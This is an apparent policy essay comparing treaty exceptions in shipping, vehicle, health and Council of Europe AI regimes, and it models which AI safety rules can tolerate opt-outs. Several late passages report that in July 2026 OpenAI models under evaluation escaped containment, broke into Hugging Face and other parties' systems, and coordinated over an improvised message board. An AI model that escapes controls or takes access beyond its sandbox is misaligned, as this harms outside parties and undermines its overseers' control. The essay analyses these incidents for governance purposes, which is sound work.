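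The interval between inspections affects what an owner will risk. Suppose an owner saves $60,000 a year by neglecting safety equipment. Each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault, which would lead to a detention costing $100,000.

| Inspections | Expected yearly loss from detention | Does neglect still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Two a year | $160,000 | No |
| One a year | $80,000 | No |
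| One every two and a half years | $32,000 | Yes |
| None, because the ship avoids strict ports | $0 | Yes |

The figures are invented, but the last row describes a real problem. Hundreds of old tankers carry Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil in breach of Western sanctions, often with doubtful insurance or under false flags. Many avoid ports with strict inspectors but still pass close to other countries' coasts, where a spill would harm people whose governments never had a chance to inspect the ship.

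### Choosing among vehicle regulations

A 1958 UN agreement gives governments more choice than SOLAS does. It has many regulations on vehicle parts such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and each party can apply as few of them as it wishes. Its roughly 60 parties include the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

Under the revised text from the United Nations (2016), a committee of all the parties adopts a draft regulation. The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them disagree within six months. Otherwise it takes effect for every party except those that disagreed or said they would not apply it. A new member may decline any or all of the existing regulations. A party can later start applying a regulation with 60 days' notice, or stop with a year's notice. The EU casts the votes of its 27 members, so it can block a draft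 alone as long as the agreement has fewer than 135 parties.

A state that applies a UN vehicle regulation must accept other parties' approvals under it. If Germany and Japan apply the same regulation on brakes, the maker of a braking system approved by German authorities can sell it in Japan without more tests. A party that doesn't apply the regulation may insist on its own tests. States that apply it may keep their national rules as an alternative, as long as they also accept the UN approval.

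Declining a regulation may therefore harm a country's manufacturers less than one would expect, since they can seek approval from an authority in another state. A government that accepts the regulation gives up its right to repeat the tests, and in return its companies get easier access to several markets with one approval.

Under mutual recognition, approval from the most lenient authority can open every participating market. The agreement has several safeguards against this. If a party finds that an approved product doesn't meet the technical requirements, the authority that approved it must get the fault corrected, normally within three months, or withdraw the approval. Other parties may ban sales in the meantime. They can also demand the information on which the approval was based. Whole-vehicle approvals can have different levels of strictness, and a party has to accept only those at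 the highest level.

These safeguards depend on someone finding the fault. Under the EU's similar approval system, Volkswagen sold about 8.5 million diesel cars whose software cut emissions properly only during official tests. American regulators had certified such cars too. The fraud was exposed in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and Californian and federal officials followed up. Because approvals were recognised across Europe, one authority's mistake applied there too, while a regulator outside the system had reason to test again. Some duplication of tests can be worthwhile, particularly when a product can behave differently during them.

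GlobalAutoRegs recorded in 2015 that, when governments were revising the 1958 agreement, a working group warned that "special provisions" for individual countries undermined mutual recognition. The group wanted to tolerate the existing exceptions without making them a regular part of the system. If every country attached its own conditions to a brake approval, a manufacturer would again have to meet each country's conditions separately.

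### The automated driving regulation in 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum that runs the agreement approved a regulation on fully automated driving. Its requirements resemble many proposals for frontier AI. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must test it in simulations, on tracks and on real roads, and prove that their virtual tests are credible. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. After sale, manufacturers must keep monitoring the system and reporting its performance, and each vehicle must record safety data.

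The Secretary-General sent the draft regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, to the parties on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). They have six months, until late January 2027, to object, so the procedure takes longer than the month or so UN News expected. If no more than a fifth disagree, the regulation will take effect at once for every party that has not opted out. In late November 2026, therefore, no state yet had to accept another's approval of an automated driving system.

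UN News also listed the United States, China and Canada among the regulation's supporters, though none of them belongs to the 1958 agreement. They take part in a parallel 1998 agreement, which produces global technical regulations without mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) recorded that the 1998 agreement's committee established a regulation on automated driving at the same session. A government that votes for such a regulation must start its national procedure for adopting it, but may ultimately decide not to adopt it.

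The two agreements let the United States and China help write a detailed safety standard without promising to accept other countries' approvals. This arrangement also suits the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators check them afterwards. The rivals now share technical language, but nobody yet knows how similarly they will apply it. The term "unreasonable risk", for example, leaves much to the judgment of whoever examines the evidence.

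### Reporting outbreaks under the health regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the International Health Regulations, which require governments to detect and report outbreaks that could threaten other countries. The present version dates from 2005 and has 197 parties, more than the UN has members.

Once a government learns of a suspicious outbreak, it has 48 hours to assess it. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if at least two of these conditions hold: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. WHO can also follow up reports from doctors, journalists or other governments and ask the state concerned to verify them, so it doesn't depend entirely on that state to volunteer information.

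The regulations also set out who decides whether a reservation is acceptable, which general treaty law leaves open. If at least a third of the other parties object and the reserving state will not withdraw its reservation, the World Health Assembly, made up of all WHO members, can reject it by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' object and purpose. When the United States entered a reservation about its federal system to the 2005 text, only Iran objected, so the reservation stood.

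### Who rejected the 2024 amendments

The latest revision of the International Health Regulations began in January 2022, when the United States proposed a broad package of amendments in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Other governments added more than 300 proposals. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each party to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee on implementation and added provisions on fairer access to medicines and vaccines.

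On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the United States rejected all the amendments. In a joint statement from the American health department (HHS), the secretaries of health and state objected that the amendments were vague, expanded WHO's role and threatened national sovereignty. According to Health Policy Watch, WHO's director-general replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and that American officials had helped negotiate the text.

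Ten other parties rejected the amendments. Argentina, Israel and Italy, like the United States, seem to have had political reasons. The remaining seven, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines, said they first needed parliamentary approval. Germany's constitution, for instance, requires a law before the country can accept such amendments. The Bundestag passed one, which also needed the upper house's consent, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

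In 2022, governments cut the time for rejecting future amendments to the International Health Regulations from 18 months to ten, so that new rules could take effect sooner. Ten months was too short for several parliaments, so governments that meant to accept the amendments had to reject them for the time being. Tacit acceptance works best for technical details that officials can approve without a vote in parliament, as in shipping.

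The eleven countries that rejected the new amendments make up fewer than 6 per cent of the parties, but they contain more than a tenth of the world's people and several of its largest pharmaceutical industries. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had also rejected the 2022 change to the deadlines. So when the new amendments took effect for most parties in September 2025, three versions of the regulations were in force at once.

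A state that rejects the amendments keeps its older duties. Germany, for example, still had to notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours while its parliament considered the amendments. It is less clear how the new alert, a "pandemic emergency", affects states that rejected them. By definition, a pandemic emergency is also a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest alert under the old text, so these states would probably have to treat it as one, without the additional provisions.

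It is harder to tell whether the United States is still bound by the regulations. HHS announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that the country had left WHO in January 2026, but WHO states that its governing bodies have yet to consider the withdrawal notice. The earlier American statement said that the amendments would have become binding despite the withdrawal, which implies that the United States expected to remain a party to the regulations. If it is still a party, it must still report under the older text. If leaving WHO also ended its obligations under the regulations, other countries would have to rely on voluntary American reports or on WHO's other sources. Rejecting the amendments without leaving WHO would have affected reporting much less.

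Even states that accept every amendment may report late or ignore other rules. During the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19, many governments restricted travel more than WHO had recommended. Governments score their own preparedness each year, and outside evaluation is voluntary. The 2024 amendments did not add penalties, and the new committee's task is to help and advise.

### What limits the damage from an exception

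The four regimes use four main devices to keep one state's exception from harming others.

| Regime | Disclosure | Audit | Loss of recognition | Action at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Notified differences, with many gaps | Compulsory for states | Yes, below ICAO's minimum | Checks on aircraft and limits on routes |
| Shipping | Objections and substitute equipment | Compulsory for states since 2016 | Yes, on clear grounds | Inspection and detention, including for non-parties |
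| Vehicles | Records of which regulations each state applies | Checks on testing bodies by national authorities | Yes, for products that fail the requirements | Bans on sales |
| Health | Published rejections and reservations | Voluntary | No equivalent | Travel and trade restrictions |

Disclosure is the least demanding device, but aviation shows that it may achieve little on its own. A government that lacks the staff to meet a standard may also lack the staff to report that it falls short. An audit can find such gaps, but Thailand had to worry about its audit mainly because other governments could limit its airlines' flights. Honest reports and fair inspections work best when they lead directly to a decision about access.

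Access works as an incentive only for operators that want it. An airline that flies only domestic routes loses nothing under Article 33, and a coastal ferry may never face a foreign inspection. In those cases, most of the danger falls on the lax state's own passengers. But an outbreak inside one country can endanger everyone before any traveller reaches a border, and so could an AI system that a company uses only in its own data centres.

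Border measures can also discourage disclosure. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa quickly identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government told WHO. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The bans in effect penalized South Africa for finding and reporting the variant early, whereas port inspectors detain ships that their owners have neglected. Governments can reduce this problem by penalizing concealment or failure to correct a fault, and by protecting states that report promptly from automatic restrictions. ICAO's standards apply a similar principle to aviation accidents by separating investigations meant to prevent another crash from proceedings to assign blame.

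## The Council of Europe AI convention and its choice on private companies

The aviation, shipping, vehicle and health regimes have operated for decades, but the only binding treaty on AI has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention forbids almost all reservations but lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which build most advanced AI systems.

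### Duties for governments and a choice for companies

The convention aims to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Chapters II to VI set out the main duties (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties must protect privacy and equality, for example, and give people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or strongly influenced. They must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Most articles in these chapters require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose laws are already adequate may not have to change anything.

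Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), it must also address the risks that all other private actors create, in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

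Suppose a welfare office uses AI to look for fraud, and a bank uses similar software to refuse loans. Norway and Ukraine have both signed the convention, and if they ratify it, both will have to apply it to the welfare office and to any company that runs the software for that office. Norway has declared that it will apply the same chapters to companies, so it would also have to make sure the bank's customers could challenge a refusal. Ukraine has chosen other measures for companies and could handle the bank differently.

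Those other measures could be weak. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) wrote that they may be administrative or even voluntary, so a party doesn't have to pass a law. Ukraine might therefore rely on a code of conduct for banks, but it could not ignore the risks. Every party must do something about private companies, but the convention's specific principles apply to those companies only if their government opts in.

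A government is supposed to make its choice on private companies by the time it ratifies, as with the compulsory declaration in the Cape Town system. But the AI convention does not say what happens if a state ratifies without a declaration.

A party can also change its declaration at any time, without a notice period, although it cannot add a reservation after joining. The drafters expected parties that begin with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation evolves. But a government could also apply the principles to companies for five years and then switch to voluntary measures. The other parties could discuss the effects of that change at their conference, but the convention gives them no right to reject it.

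### What the convention leaves out

The convention has several exclusions that apply whatever a party declares about companies.

| Article | What a party may leave out | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3(2) | Activities that protect its national security interests | They must respect international law and the party's democratic institutions |
| 3(3) | Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law stays in |
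| 3(4) | National defence | None in the convention, though other international law still applies |
| 33 | For a federal state, some duties that fall within the powers of its constituent states | The central government must apply the convention |

Article 34 permits only a reservation under the federal clause. If the United States ratified with that reservation, it would have to apply the convention to federal agencies. On matters within the powers of California or Texas, it would only have to inform the state authorities and encourage them to act.

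The research exclusion covers much of the frontier AI work that worries people. A developer that tests an unreleased model on invented data, on its own computers, would normally fall outside the convention. If the model escaped during the test and copied patients' records from a hospital, the exclusion would arguably no longer apply, because the test would have interfered with privacy. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that once a developer makes a system available, its earlier design and development should in principle comply too, but by then any harm during development would have been done.

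The national security exclusion depends on the purpose of an activity rather than on the technology. If an intelligence agency and a supermarket use the same face-recognition software, only the agency's security work is exempt. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But a government does not have to declare which activities it treats as security work, so outsiders will know less about this exemption than about the government's policy on companies.

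### How the negotiators reached a compromise

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, relies mainly on interviews for evidence on the negotiations. The Council of Europe's members had votes, while the United States and ten other non-member states took part as observers. Even so, American officials and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, dominated the talks.

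The United States would accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including work companies do for public agencies. Congress had not agreed on a general AI law, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its negotiators therefore wanted the treaty to leave private companies out unless a government chose to include them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported this position.

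The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments exempt them. This approach matched the EU's AI Act, then in draft, which regulates companies as well as public bodies. But the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, cared more about wide membership than about strict terms. They could accept a looser treaty because the AI Act would apply in the EU anyway.

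Both models would have let governments spare their companies from the treaty's obligations, and they differed mainly in what a government would have to announce. The Commission's model would have required the United States to declare that it was exempting American companies from a human rights treaty, while the final text allowed it to say that it was taking "other appropriate measures". Galbraith's argument that the framing of treaty options matters seems to apply here, since American negotiators cared a great deal about a difference with little legal effect.

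Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, and credits the Commission with the requirement that each party state its choice. His description fits Chapters II to VI, but a party that declines to apply those chapters to companies must still address private-sector risks under Article 3(1)(b). The treaty therefore does not simply exclude companies, contrary to what he suggests elsewhere.

The United States wanted broader coverage of national security than the EU did. American officials argued that democracies should not exempt themselves, and that a treaty covering security work would keep out governments such as China's unless they accepted limits on that work. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States eventually gave way.

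Campaign groups objected to both exclusions, arguing that most risks to human rights come from how private companies design and use AI. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* also called the choice a "get-out clause for the private sector". That description would be fair if a party offered only a voluntary code that companies ignored. The party would still have to defend that code to the other parties, though, because each party must report on its measures for private companies.

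Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's coverage of public and private actors reflects its origin in the Council of Europe. Human rights treaties mainly bind governments, which may have to protect people from companies. Negotiators working in that tradition had a model for setting stricter rules for public bodies than for private actors.

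### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl) listed 21 signatures and one ratification for the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, signed on the first day. The other eleven signed over the next 21 months, ending with Albania in June 2026. Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

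The EU is the only signatory that has ratified the convention. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău. News coverage up to early December reported no other ratification.

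The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three member ratifications still needed will probably have to come from the 15 signatories that belong to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Once these requirements are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more ratifications, including three from members, arrived in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

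Some websites claim that this has already happened. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says that the convention had passed the threshold and would take effect on 1 November 2025, and lists Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The Dutch register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed separately.

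Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice | Ratified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | No |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Other appropriate measures | No |
| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI, through the AI Act | Yes |

The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to make a declaration, so their signatures show little about what they would require of companies. The United States has made no declaration.

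The choice probably helped secure the American signature. Hoxtell reports that American negotiators called the opt-in model the only way the United States could sign. Negotiators have a motive to exaggerate what they need, but the claim is plausible because the administration had no law through which to impose the principles on companies. The case is weaker for small countries with few AI developers, such as Andorra and San Marino, which might have signed a stricter text just as readily.

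The United States signed the convention but may not become a party. The Biden administration left office about four months after signing, and Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. The concession the United States obtained is still in the treaty, and any other party may use it.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives two reasons why ratification is slow. Governments may need parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new domestic rules. They may also hesitate because, once the treaty takes effect, the Conference of the Parties would begin work and could interpret the text and develop common expectations. Until then, governments get credit for supporting an AI treaty without having to carry it out. The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis the article relays, calls this "expressive hard law",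 a binding treaty that so far serves mostly as a signal.

Signatories must already avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty does not require them to do the detailed work in Chapters II to VI, such as creating complaint procedures or supervising risk assessments.

### The EU's choice and the AI Act

In its declaration, the EU says it will apply the convention's principles to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU "through the implementation of" the AI Act. It adds that other EU laws may contribute. Lawmakers had adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. According to Hoxtell, EU officials expected compliance with the Act to satisfy the convention, and this expectation guided their negotiating position.

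The EU's acceptance of the stricter option is therefore weak evidence that the convention changed its policy. This is the selection effect that von Stein described for the IMF. The convention might still make that policy harder to reverse, because other parties could ask whether the EU still met its declaration if it later weakened the AI Act. It is unclear how much this would restrain European lawmakers, since the EU could also amend the declaration.

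The same problem could affect research on later members. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein normally adopt EU rules for the single market. Seven other signatories, including Ukraine, Moldova and Albania, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt EU law to join. So ten of the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed from outside the EU have a reason besides the convention to regulate companies as the AI Act does. If they eventually do so, researchers who simply compare them with non-members could mistake an effect of the EU's market and enlargement policy for an effect of the convention.

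Ukraine might benefit from being able to amend its declaration. It could ratify now with "other appropriate measures" and agree to apply the convention's principles to companies after adopting European AI law. Under a uniform duty, it might have postponed ratification until that law was ready. But Ukraine has not ratified under the flexible rule either, so this advantage remains theoretical.

Under Article 27, EU members will continue to apply EU rules among themselves on matters that the convention covers. If a French customer complained about a German company's AI system, for instance, the AI Act and other EU law would matter more than the convention. The treaty would add most for Europe in its relations with countries outside the EU, none of which has ratified it.

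### A slower start than the cybercrime convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime offers a useful comparison because it also needed five ratifications, including three from member states.

| | Cybercrime convention | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 23 November 2001 | 5 September 2024 |
| First ratification | After seven months, by Albania | After 20 months, by the EU |
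| Ratifications after 25 months | Four | One |
| Fifth ratification | After nearly 28 months, by Lithuania | Not by early December 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | Not yet |

The AI convention would need its other four ratifications by about 29 December 2026 to match the earlier treaty's pace. That is possible but unlikely, given that it received only one in its first 25 months.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the EU acts for 27 countries under the AI convention. Four of the first five states to ratify the cybercrime convention (Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania) are now EU members. The AI convention would have entered into force on 1 September if each EU member had ratified it separately on 15 May 2026. In practice, the 27 parliaments would have acted at different times, but only a few of them would be needed to reach the threshold.

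The cybercrime convention was not obviously easier to carry out. It requires states to criminalize certain acts and give their police specific powers over electronic evidence, although it allows reservations to some provisions. But it offers clearer practical benefits, because a government that joins can ask other members for evidence and help in investigations, which becomes more useful as membership grows. The AI convention provides for exchanges of information, but it mainly benefits people who already live under the party's own laws, and a government can protect them without joining.

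Early entry into force would also be weak evidence of the AI convention's eventual reach. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania brought the cybercrime convention into force. The United States ratified it in 2006, Germany in 2009, Britain in 2011 and Japan in 2012. The cybercrime convention now has more than 80 parties, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan’s Kurultai ratifies Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*. Four small countries could likewise bring the AI convention into force within months without extending it to any frontier laboratory.

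### Compliance and frontier safety

Nobody can yet assess compliance, because no government is bound by all of the convention's duties. Each party must submit a report covering both public bodies and private companies within two years of becoming a party. If the convention took effect in April 2027, the EU's first report would be due by April 2029. The conference will decide the format. A useful report would state which measures a government applies to companies, how many companies they cover and how often officials found breaches. If governments describe only their laws, researchers will learn little about what companies do.

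Enforcement will depend mostly on each party's own institutions. Article 26 requires independent national bodies with enough powers and resources to oversee compliance. But the convention creates no international inspectors or penalties, and parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. As with the human rights treaties that Neumayer and others studied, the convention may therefore have the most effect in countries whose courts and regulators would enforce similar duties anyway.

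The convention would be a poor model for limits on frontier AI even if many states ratified it. It does not cap the computation used in training, set a deadline for reporting incidents or give foreign evaluators a right to examine models. Article 16 does require each party to consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but each party judges incompatibility for itself, and the article covers uses of AI rather than the training of more capable systems.

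The convention's provision closest to frontier safety is probably Article 25, which requires parties to exchange information about significant risks "as appropriate", including risks that arise in research. This duty applies despite the research exclusion in Article 3(3), so a government that learned of dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model might have to warn other parties if the behaviour threatened human rights or democracy. The words "as appropriate" would leave the government considerable room to delay or refuse.

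The convention's preamble allows for further treaties on specific issues, so its parties could try to add stricter safety rules. But the Council of Europe's mandate excludes national defence, and China could join the convention only if every party agreed. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reported that in November 2026 the European Parliament called for a different international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies with consequences for global security.

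## Which AI safety rules cannot be varied locally

Negotiators of an AI safety agreement would have to decide which rules would still work if one state were exempt. Economists have studied the more general problem of how a group's safety depends on what each member does.

### When the least careful state sets the level

A public good is a benefit that people share whether or not they contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways separate contributions to such a good can combine. Under summation, the contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. If three states put 10, 10 and 1 units of effort into a shared protection, they get 21 units under summation, 1 under weakest link and 10 under best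 shot.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to treaties in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up no matter where they take place. American research on polio vaccines was a best shot that helped people everywhere. Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because a single country where the disease survives can reinfect the others.

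An exception does much more damage to some international efforts than to others. If a country with 2 per cent of the world's emissions leaves a climate treaty, the other parties keep most of what they achieved, whereas an eradication campaign fails if the same country drops out.

Hirshleifer also showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short of what the group needs under the weakest-link rule than under summation, which seems to weaken the case for binding rules. A contributor that does less than the others lowers its own protection too, so it can't just free ride on their effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, finding the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

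But cooperation is this easy only if every contributor values the protection enough to pay for it. Suppose a unit of effort costs each government 1. Nine governments value each unit of shared protection at 3, and the tenth values it at 0.5. The tenth contributes nothing, so all ten get no protection, and the other nine have no reason to spend anything. Barrett expects a related problem with bioterrorism. Governments can't rely on one another to stop an attack, so they are likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Similarly, a government that expected a careless foreign laboratory to lose control of an AI model might protect its own networks and neglect safety at its own laboratories.

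Smallpox eradication was a favourable case for cooperation because, by Barrett's account, about $100 million in international assistance helped to produce benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with the disease also had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last state to accept a limit on AI training could have a strong reason to refuse, because it would gain the largest lead over its rivals when all of them held back.

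Barrett warns that a treaty may be unsuitable for a weakest-link good, because every state must help provide the good and a treaty binds only the states that join. This is less of a problem for AI as long as only a few states host frontier developers, because a treaty could then work with only those states as members.

### Ten host states and one exception

Suppose ten states host frontier developers, and a common rule keeps each state's chance of a serious AI escape or theft at 1 per cent a year. If the ten risks are independent, the chance that every state avoids such an event in a given year is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one event is 9.6 per cent. The table shows how different exceptions to the rule change the chance of at least one event.

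| Situation | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten host states follow the rule | 9.6% |
| One host opts out and its own chance becomes 20% | 26.9% |
| One host opts out and the other nine halve their risks to 0.5% | 23.5% |
| A weaker common rule leaves all ten hosts at 2% | 18.3% |
| Thirty states without frontier developers opt out | 9.6% |

One opt-out by a host nearly triples the joint chance. The other nine hosts can do little about this, because the joint chance would still be 20 per cent even if they eliminated their own risks. Thirty opt-outs by states without developers would not change it at all. Which states opt out therefore matters much more than how many do, and a count of reservations would be a poor measure of how well a treaty works.

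The figures are invented, and real risks are not independent. Several laboratories may use the same flawed software, for example. In the extreme case where one shared flaw causes every failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 per cent under the rule, and a single opt-out raises it to at least 20 per cent. Shared flaws can make an exception relatively more damaging.

The risk also accumulates. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 9.6 per cent becomes 63 per cent, and a yearly risk of 26.9 per cent becomes 96 per cent. If one escape could be catastrophic, a 1 per cent yearly risk in each state is far too high, and the common rule would have to be stricter as well as closed to opt-outs.

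A state without a frontier developer may later host data centres that hold copies of a foreign company's model, or attract a company that wants to avoid its home country's rules. An opt-out that was harmless when the state made it would then become dangerous.

### Four questions about a rule

Negotiators can judge whether an AI rule resembles this example by asking whether the harm crosses borders, whether the activity can move elsewhere, whether lax rules give a competitive advantage, and whether other states rely on the same measurement.

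The best recent evidence of how far harm can spread comes from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, when its models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also reached a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of these outsiders had any say in how OpenAI contained its models.

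Hugging Face and Modal Labs both have their headquarters in New York, so these breaches are not clear examples of harm abroad. But Hugging Face stores models and data for users around the world, and the agents reached it over the internet, so they would have faced no extra technical obstacle if the company had been in Paris or Seoul. The case is good evidence that a containment failure can harm third parties anywhere, though the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

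The activity can also move. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A company can therefore keep its engineers in one state and run its training in another. A rule that applied only where the company had its headquarters, or only where the chips were, would leave a gap.

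Barrett describes how countries that cut pollution raise their industries' costs, which shifts some production to countries that don't. An exemption from AI safety rules could save companies time as well as money. If mandatory tests delayed American models by two months and Chinese companies were exempt, the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates would shrink to five. The pressure to abandon the tests would therefore probably be greater than if they only cost money.

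Measurement rules need to be uniform when one government acts on another's figures. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only a model's initial training or also later improvements and use. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP for initial training and 4 × 10²³ for improvements. Under a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would be legal in a state that counts only initial training but illegal in one that counts both. The two governments could honestly report full compliance while enforcing different limits.

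The question about borders should come first, because there is little reason to forbid an exception if the harm stays within the country making it or if other states can keep the harm out at their borders. The answers on movement and competition show how far one exception would push other governments to loosen their own rules. Where states rely on shared measurements, the treaty has to set uniform definitions, even if it lets the duties vary.

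### Sorting the main AI safety rules

The table applies the four questions to eight kinds of rule. The answers are rough judgments, and some would change with the technology.

| Rule | Harm crosses borders? | Activity can move? | Laxity gives an advantage? | Others rely on the measurement? | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute or capability limits | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | Same limit for all |
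| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | Same result, different methods |
| Containment of agents under test | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | Same result, different methods |
| Release of dangerous open weights | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Same limit for all |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Little | Yes | Same definitions and first deadline |
| Pre-release evaluation | Often | Yes | Some | Yes | Same minimum tests, with extra tests optional |
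| Labelling of AI-made content | Partly | Yes | Little | Partly | Optional |
| Liability and penalties | Partly | Partly | Some | Little | Mostly optional, with a minimum |

Compute limits come closest to requiring a uniform treaty. As Scholefield and colleagues record, the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, while President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. That tenfold gap did limited harm because the thresholds triggered oversight rather than a ban. Under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, the same gap would let companies in one state train models that every other party had forbidden.

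A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief will look for the least protected copy. Suppose a company keeps copies in three countries, each with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 1.5 per cent. If one country drops its security rules and the chance of theft there rises to 5 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 5.9 per cent. That country may have no AI developers of its own, so a security rule should cover every state that hosts copies of frontier models.

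When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them, and no government can recall the copies. The most permissive state therefore decides for everyone, which makes open release the purest weakest-link case in the table. But open models also help researchers and countries that can't afford to train their own. A common limit on publishing weights would be easier to defend if it applied only to models with specified dangerous capabilities, and only when a release would add to what people could already download.

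Incident reporting is different because prompt warnings from nine states remain useful even if a tenth reports late. A state could therefore have longer to submit its full analysis, as long as it sent a short first notice on time. The definition of an incident is harder to vary. Axios reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff decided not to stop the evaluation. If that alert had started a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 30 June, before the July breach. A definition that covered only confirmed damage to outsiders would not have required a report until after the breach.

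When China concealed the first SARS outbreak, other countries lost time in which they could have protected themselves. But the international health rules then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS, as Barrett notes. A fixed list of AI incidents could similarly miss a new kind of failure, so the treaty should also require reports of unexpected events that could have effects abroad.

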